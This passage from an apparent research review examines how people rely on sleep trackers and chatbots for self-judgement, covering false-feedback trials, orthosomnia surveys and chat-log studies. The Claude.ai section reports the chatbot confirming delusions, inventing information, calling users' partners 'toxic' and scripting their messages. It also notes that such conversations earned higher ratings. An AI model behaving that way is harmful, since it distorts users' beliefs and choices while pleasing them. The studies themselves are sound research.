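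Physical measurements provide better protection against participants trying to please the researcher. People can stop running early or tick "tired" on a form, but they can't decide how much of a hormone to release after lunch. This makes Turnwald and colleagues' fullness results more persuasive than their endurance results. The insomnia experiment's fatigue ratings also call for some caution, since its only objective measures showed no clear effect.

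Robson and colleagues hid their purpose from participants better than the other researchers did, and they found no effect. They also gave the weakest feedback, so we can't tell whether the disguise explains the lack of an effect.

Nearly all of these experiments ended within a day, often within minutes of the false message, but a tracker gives its owner a new score every morning for years. The effect of bad scores might build up, as a person who is repeatedly told that she sleeps badly comes to think of herself as a bad sleeper. It might equally wear off once she has had a few excellent days after terrible scores. Experiments with a single invented result can't show which happens.

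### Putting false feedback into a trial

One trial set out to test repeated false feedback on ordinary tracker users. According to the entry on Syfrah, it recruited people aged 25 to 65 with mild to moderate sleep trouble who had never used a sleep tracker. Participants were to wear a Fitbit and earbuds that record brain activity for two weeks and get daily feedback. One group would get accurate data, a second would get accurate data with educational material, a third would see its hours of sleep inflated by 10%, and a fourth would see them cut by 10%. Seven hours of sleep would appear as about 7 hours 40 minutes to the third group and 6 hours 20 minutes to the fourth.

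The sponsor, the earbud maker NextSense, stopped the trial because it couldn't verify whether participants had opened the messages containing their feedback. It reports a preliminary analysis of 40 people but has posted no results. Forty people in four groups would have been too few anyway, because comparing two groups of ten would reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, larger than any that Gavriloff and colleagues found.

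The design is still a good one because it can separate the effect of insight from the effect of suggestion. If people benefit from knowing the truth about their sleep, those given accurate data should do better than both groups given false data. If they benefit from reassurance, the group given inflated numbers should do best and the group given deflated numbers worst. The tracker trials described earlier could not separate these effects, because they compared feedback with no feedback or with feedback plus something else.

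Another option is to show some people their own data and others a stranger's. The two groups would then see equally good news on average and differ only in whether the scores matched the person. The researchers would also have to ask people how much they trusted their scores, because those shown a stranger's data might notice that something was wrong and stop looking. A difference between the groups might then reflect only lost trust.

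Such a trial would need to be large, because the difference between true and false feedback is likely to be smaller than the difference between feedback and no feedback. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group. Lee and colleagues had 119 in each group, and the sleep and genetic experiments had far fewer.

False feedback is hard to justify when people might base serious decisions on it. A week of inflated sleep scores does little harm, but a falsely low estimate of heart risk could persuade someone to refuse a statin. Valid risk models often give the same person different estimates, so researchers could instead randomly choose which of two defensible figures each patient sees, say 9% or 12%, and compare what the patients do next. This would deceive nobody, and any difference between the groups would come from the number itself, since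 their actual risks would be the same on average.

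## Surveys, usage records and case reports on how people rely on these tools

Most of the false-feedback experiments ended within a day, and researchers decided what people saw. In ordinary life, people pick their own tools and may use them for years. Chat logs, surveys and doctors' case reports record this use. But nobody assigned these people to a tool at random, so it is hard to separate the tool's effects from their reasons for using it.

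### Asking a chatbot for the verdict

Cheng and colleagues used their classification of personal questions to measure how often people ask chatbots for a verdict. They call these requests "oracle" questions and distinguish them from milder ones that leave the conclusion to the user.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted the messages into nine categories. On 219 test messages, its category matched one human expert's 72% of the time and a second expert's 74% of the time, about as often as the two experts agreed with each other.

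The researchers applied this method to two public collections of chats. From WildChat, which covers ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, they first removed messages with no personal element. Of the 60,376 that remained, 18% were personal questions of either kind. Such questions were rare overall, at about 11,000 messages from 1.8 million English-language conversations. In ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection of 8,526 messages from 1,058 people, the share was 38%.

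When people wanted to understand someone or judge whether something was right, more than 90% of their questions were oracle questions, compared with only about half when they were choosing what to do or writing a personal message. People seem fairly willing to consider several options, but they rarely ask for several explanations of a friend's behaviour.

People who ask for a verdict don't always accept it. They also ask friends questions like "Does this text mean that she is upset?" and sometimes ignore their opinions. Cheng and colleagues did not measure what users did with the answers they got. The trial of GPT-4o provides better evidence on this, and in it three-quarters of people with a problem said they had followed the advice.

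### People who saw their own records

Cheng and colleagues also asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude in the US to upload their chat histories, which held 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The odds that any one of a person's personal questions was an oracle question rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in 60% of their personal questions would do so in about 68% a year later. Oracle questions stayed at about the same share of all messages, partly because people asked the chatbot to write fewer personal messages for them. The chatbots also improved over those years, so people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts were getting better.

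Before seeing any results, participants ranked their uses from memory. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. In 49% of cases where an oracle use was among someone's actual top three, the person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom, compared with 19% for the milder uses. Some of these mismatches may be because people interpreted the categories differently from how the model applied them.

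The researchers then showed each person charts of their use, with examples from their own messages. These charts were a self-knowledge tool, and 51 of the 52 participants accepted them as accurate. People also accept invented profiles, but here participants could check the charts' specific details against messages they had written. Two-thirds expressed surprise, and one described feeling "a little gross".

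Afterwards, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted, 25 said they used it about the right amount and 4 said they used it less than they wanted. The question covered all AI use, including work, so the answers don't show that 23 people regretted asking for verdicts. The question also came straight after a report that many had found uncomfortable. In a separate answer, 19 people said they intended to ask fewer oracle questions, but nobody checked whether they did.

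When asked how a chatbot should respond to personal questions, 24 participants wanted an equal mix of direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. One participant said they asked AI to decide during stressful periods and worked things out alone once life calmed down.

The 52 participants are not typical users. Of 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified because they used chatbots often and for personal matters, and 52 of those completed the study.

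Two further analyses looked for causes. In an experiment with 520 people, 20.0% of messages were oracle questions when people believed they were discussing a decision with an AI, compared with 11.1% when they believed they were talking to another participant. Both partners were language models, but the researchers had told one to act like a person, so its replies may explain some of the gap. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5% to one that contradicted its users and 4.4% to a balanced one. How a chatbot behaves therefore seems to affect how often people ask it oracle questions, but flattery didn't prompt more of them than contradiction did.

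### Handing decisions to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after people ask a question. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not the user's own, or with actions that didn't fit the user's values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's account of the study.

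| What Claude could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

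Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic.

The rates for severe cases are uncertain because they are so low. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for false beliefs, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it flagged. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise. They also counted conversations rather than people, so a thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand users or from fifty users who had twenty each.

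The summaries include examples of people handing over decisions. Some users asked Claude again and again whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others got complete scripts for romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Most people accepted these answers with little resistance. This resembles the narrative deference that worries Osler, but the beliefs at risk were most often about what someone else was thinking.

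Claude did not push these users into giving up control. They usually asked for the verdict or the script, and Claude supplied it.

About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of Claude, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These figures would not include people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

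### High ratings until people regret it

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. This finding is less informative than it sounds because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, the most common severe problem.

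Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more willing to hand over decisions or to discuss personal troubles. Alternatively, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have rated fewer ordinary conversations, leaving troubled ones as a larger share. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

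### Patients who trusted their trackers

Kelly Glazer Baron, a psychologist then at Rush University in Chicago, and colleagues coined the word "orthosomnia" in *Orthosomnia* (2017), a report on three patients. The word means an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep and is modeled on "orthorexia", an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating.

Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* describes the three cases. Mr R, aged 39, concluded from the data on a tracker his girlfriend gave him that he felt tired and irritable only after sleeping for less than eight hours. He then felt pressure each night to make it show eight. Ms B, aged 27, woke up feeling unrefreshed, and her Fitbit also recorded poor sleep. When a night of laboratory recording showed plenty of deep sleep, she asked why her Fitbit data were different. All three patients spent more time in bed to raise their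 totals, which sleep therapists advise against.

Mr R deferred to his tracker more clearly than Ms B did, since he used it to define a good night. Ms B had two sources of evidence, her own tiredness and the Fitbit, against the results of one night in a laboratory. Her conclusion about her deep sleep was probably wrong, but she hadn't simply relied on the device instead of her own judgement. Baron considered it unusual that she believed the Fitbit was more accurate than the laboratory.

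The third patient, a 69-year-old man, benefited from his tracker. It helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and he was able to stop taking sleeping pills. Baron stresses that trackers are not a valid way to diagnose apnea.

Since trying harder to sleep can backfire, trying to raise a sleep score could plausibly make sleep worse, as Pham (2026) argues in a review also called *Orthosomnia*. But all three of Baron's patients had gone to a clinic for help, which people whose trackers cause no trouble have no reason to do. Case reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or whether these patients would have worried about their sleep without a tracker.

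### How many people worry about their sleep data

Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend mostly on the definition. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults. Participants counted as cases if they used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. Prevalence was 3.0% with the strictest of the three main cut-offs, 8.6% with the middle one and 14.0% with the most lenient. Half of the participants were 21 or younger and 81% were women, so they did not resemble the general population.

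The lenient figure is not very informative about trackers. Of the 83 people who met the other three conditions, 73 also passed the lowest cut-off, so almost anyone with insomnia symptoms and a tracker counted as a case. At least half of the people without trackers also scored that high on the worry questionnaire. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* introduces a questionnaire for the condition and points out that the one Jahrami and colleagues used was not designed to measure it.

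Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep in the age of technology*, surveyed 1,002 Norwegian adults in 2024, of whom 461 had used a sleep app. About 48% of users said they had learned a lot about their sleep, but only 13% said their sleep had improved. About 16% said the app had made them worry more, and 3% said they slept worse because of it. These percentages combine the study's separate counts for men and women, because its overall table repeats the men's figures.

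Users aged 18 to 35 were the most likely to say the app had increased their worry (23.5%, compared with 4.7% of those aged 66 and over). People with insomnia reported more bad effects than people without it. Only about one in five of the people invited took part.

Canadians were more positive in a 2021 survey of 1,200 people. In *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 45% of the 231 respondents who had used a sleep wearable thought it had helped their sleep, while 4.5% reported a bad effect. The answer options may have contributed to this result, since they included three grades of "positive" but only one "negative".

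The Canadian users also slept about an hour less than non-users. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't establish whether the shorter sleep or the device use came first. People with sleep disorders were more likely to have used a device, and someone who sleeps badly has more reason to buy a tracker. The difference in hours remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosed sleep disorders, but that adjustment leaves out everyone with an undiagnosed problem.

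### Students choosing colleges and careers

The largest of these student surveys is reported in EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026). EAB sells enrolment services to colleges, including help with appearing in AI search results, so it has an interest in showing that AI matters. It surveyed 5,095 US high-school students in late 2025 and found that 46% used AI in their college search, up from 26% that spring. Of those, 62% had asked it to find schools that suited them. EAB also reports that 18% of students had dropped a school from their list because of what AI told them.

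Far fewer students trusted it, so many were evidently relying on AI without deferring to it. Only 7% named AI among their one or two most trusted sources, and 37% chose "skeptical" to describe their feelings about using it, more than chose any other word.

The students' comments show why it is hard to tell from a survey whether a chatbot influenced a decision or only confirmed it, since students in both situations would tick the same box. One student had told the chatbot that cost and staying in state mattered and campus life did not, and wrote that it "confirmed" a particular school was the right fit. That student may have learned nothing new. Another asked for a personality quiz to find out what career would suit them, and the answer could easily have shaped what they did next.

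CDI's *A fifth of graduates use AI tools for ‘careers advice’* reports a British survey of more than 4,000 students and graduates, in which nearly a fifth had used AI for careers advice and 84% rated it helpful. It would take years to find out whether the advice was good. EAB reports that 43% of students say AI will influence the career they pursue, but this figure appears among their worries about jobs and the value of college, so it does not measure how many take career advice from a chatbot.

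### People who doubt, check or give up

Many users are wary of these tools. Many students have caught AI making mistakes, but fewer than half regularly check its output, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026). That survey covered AI output in general. People may check a claim about history more readily than a claim about themselves, because they know where to look up the history.

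Some people use a tool to test a hunch. One student in EAB's survey asked AI to compare two colleges, then double-checked the answers and found most were right. Dion and colleagues describe a study in which tracking sleep over time helped people identify what was disturbing it, although some also found the tracking stressful. A man who suspects that late coffee keeps him awake can skip it on some nights and compare the results. He relies on the tracker, but he chose the question and will notice if the answer makes no sense.

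Older users may find tracking less stressful. In *Night Watch*, a 2026 survey of 103 older adults, 89% agreed that their sleep data were useful, and 54% disagreed that tracking made them stressed or anxious.

According to market research cited by Finkelstein and colleagues, more than half of US buyers of activity trackers had stopped using them. Stopping can be a good decision if someone has learned how far she usually walks or noticed that the numbers upset her, but she may also stop because the strap broke. The Norwegian and Canadian surveys combined current and former users, so they don't show how many people stopped or why.

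Surveys that include only current users can miss much of the harm. Suppose 100 people buy a sleep tracker and it makes 20 of them anxious. If 15 of those 20 stop using it, along with 40 of the other 80, 45 users remain, of whom 5 are anxious. A survey of current users would find anxiety in 11% of them, although the tracker made 20% of buyers anxious.

### Judgement before and after the tool

None of these studies tested how well people judged themselves without help both before they started using a tool and after long use. The donated chat histories cover the longest period, more than three and a half years in all, but they record what people asked, not how well they could have answered for themselves. A user who asks for more verdicts each year may be losing confidence in her own judgement, bringing the chatbot harder problems, or finding that its answers are usually sensible.

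Some people already doubted themselves before they used AI. One of the 52 donors said they habitually asked AI what to do because they constantly doubted themselves and worried about saying the wrong thing. Without a measure of that self-doubt from before the first chat, nobody can tell whether the chatbot increased it, reduced it or had no effect.

Two of the trials described earlier come closer. NITE compared people's estimates of their sleep with sensor readings at the start and after five weeks, but one group could see its Fitbit data throughout, so its later estimates were not unaided. The trial in Chongqing tested students' career reasoning after taking the chatbot away, but it lasted only a few weeks and has not reported results.

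Sleep would be a good subject for the full test because people's judgements can be checked. Participants would first spend two weeks estimating their sleep each morning while wearing a monitor that showed them no data. Half of them, chosen at random, would then use a tracker for a year. After that, everyone would give up any tracker and repeat the two weeks. The tracker users' estimates would be closer to the monitor's than the other group's if the tracker had taught them to judge their own sleep, and further off if they had come to depend on its morning score.
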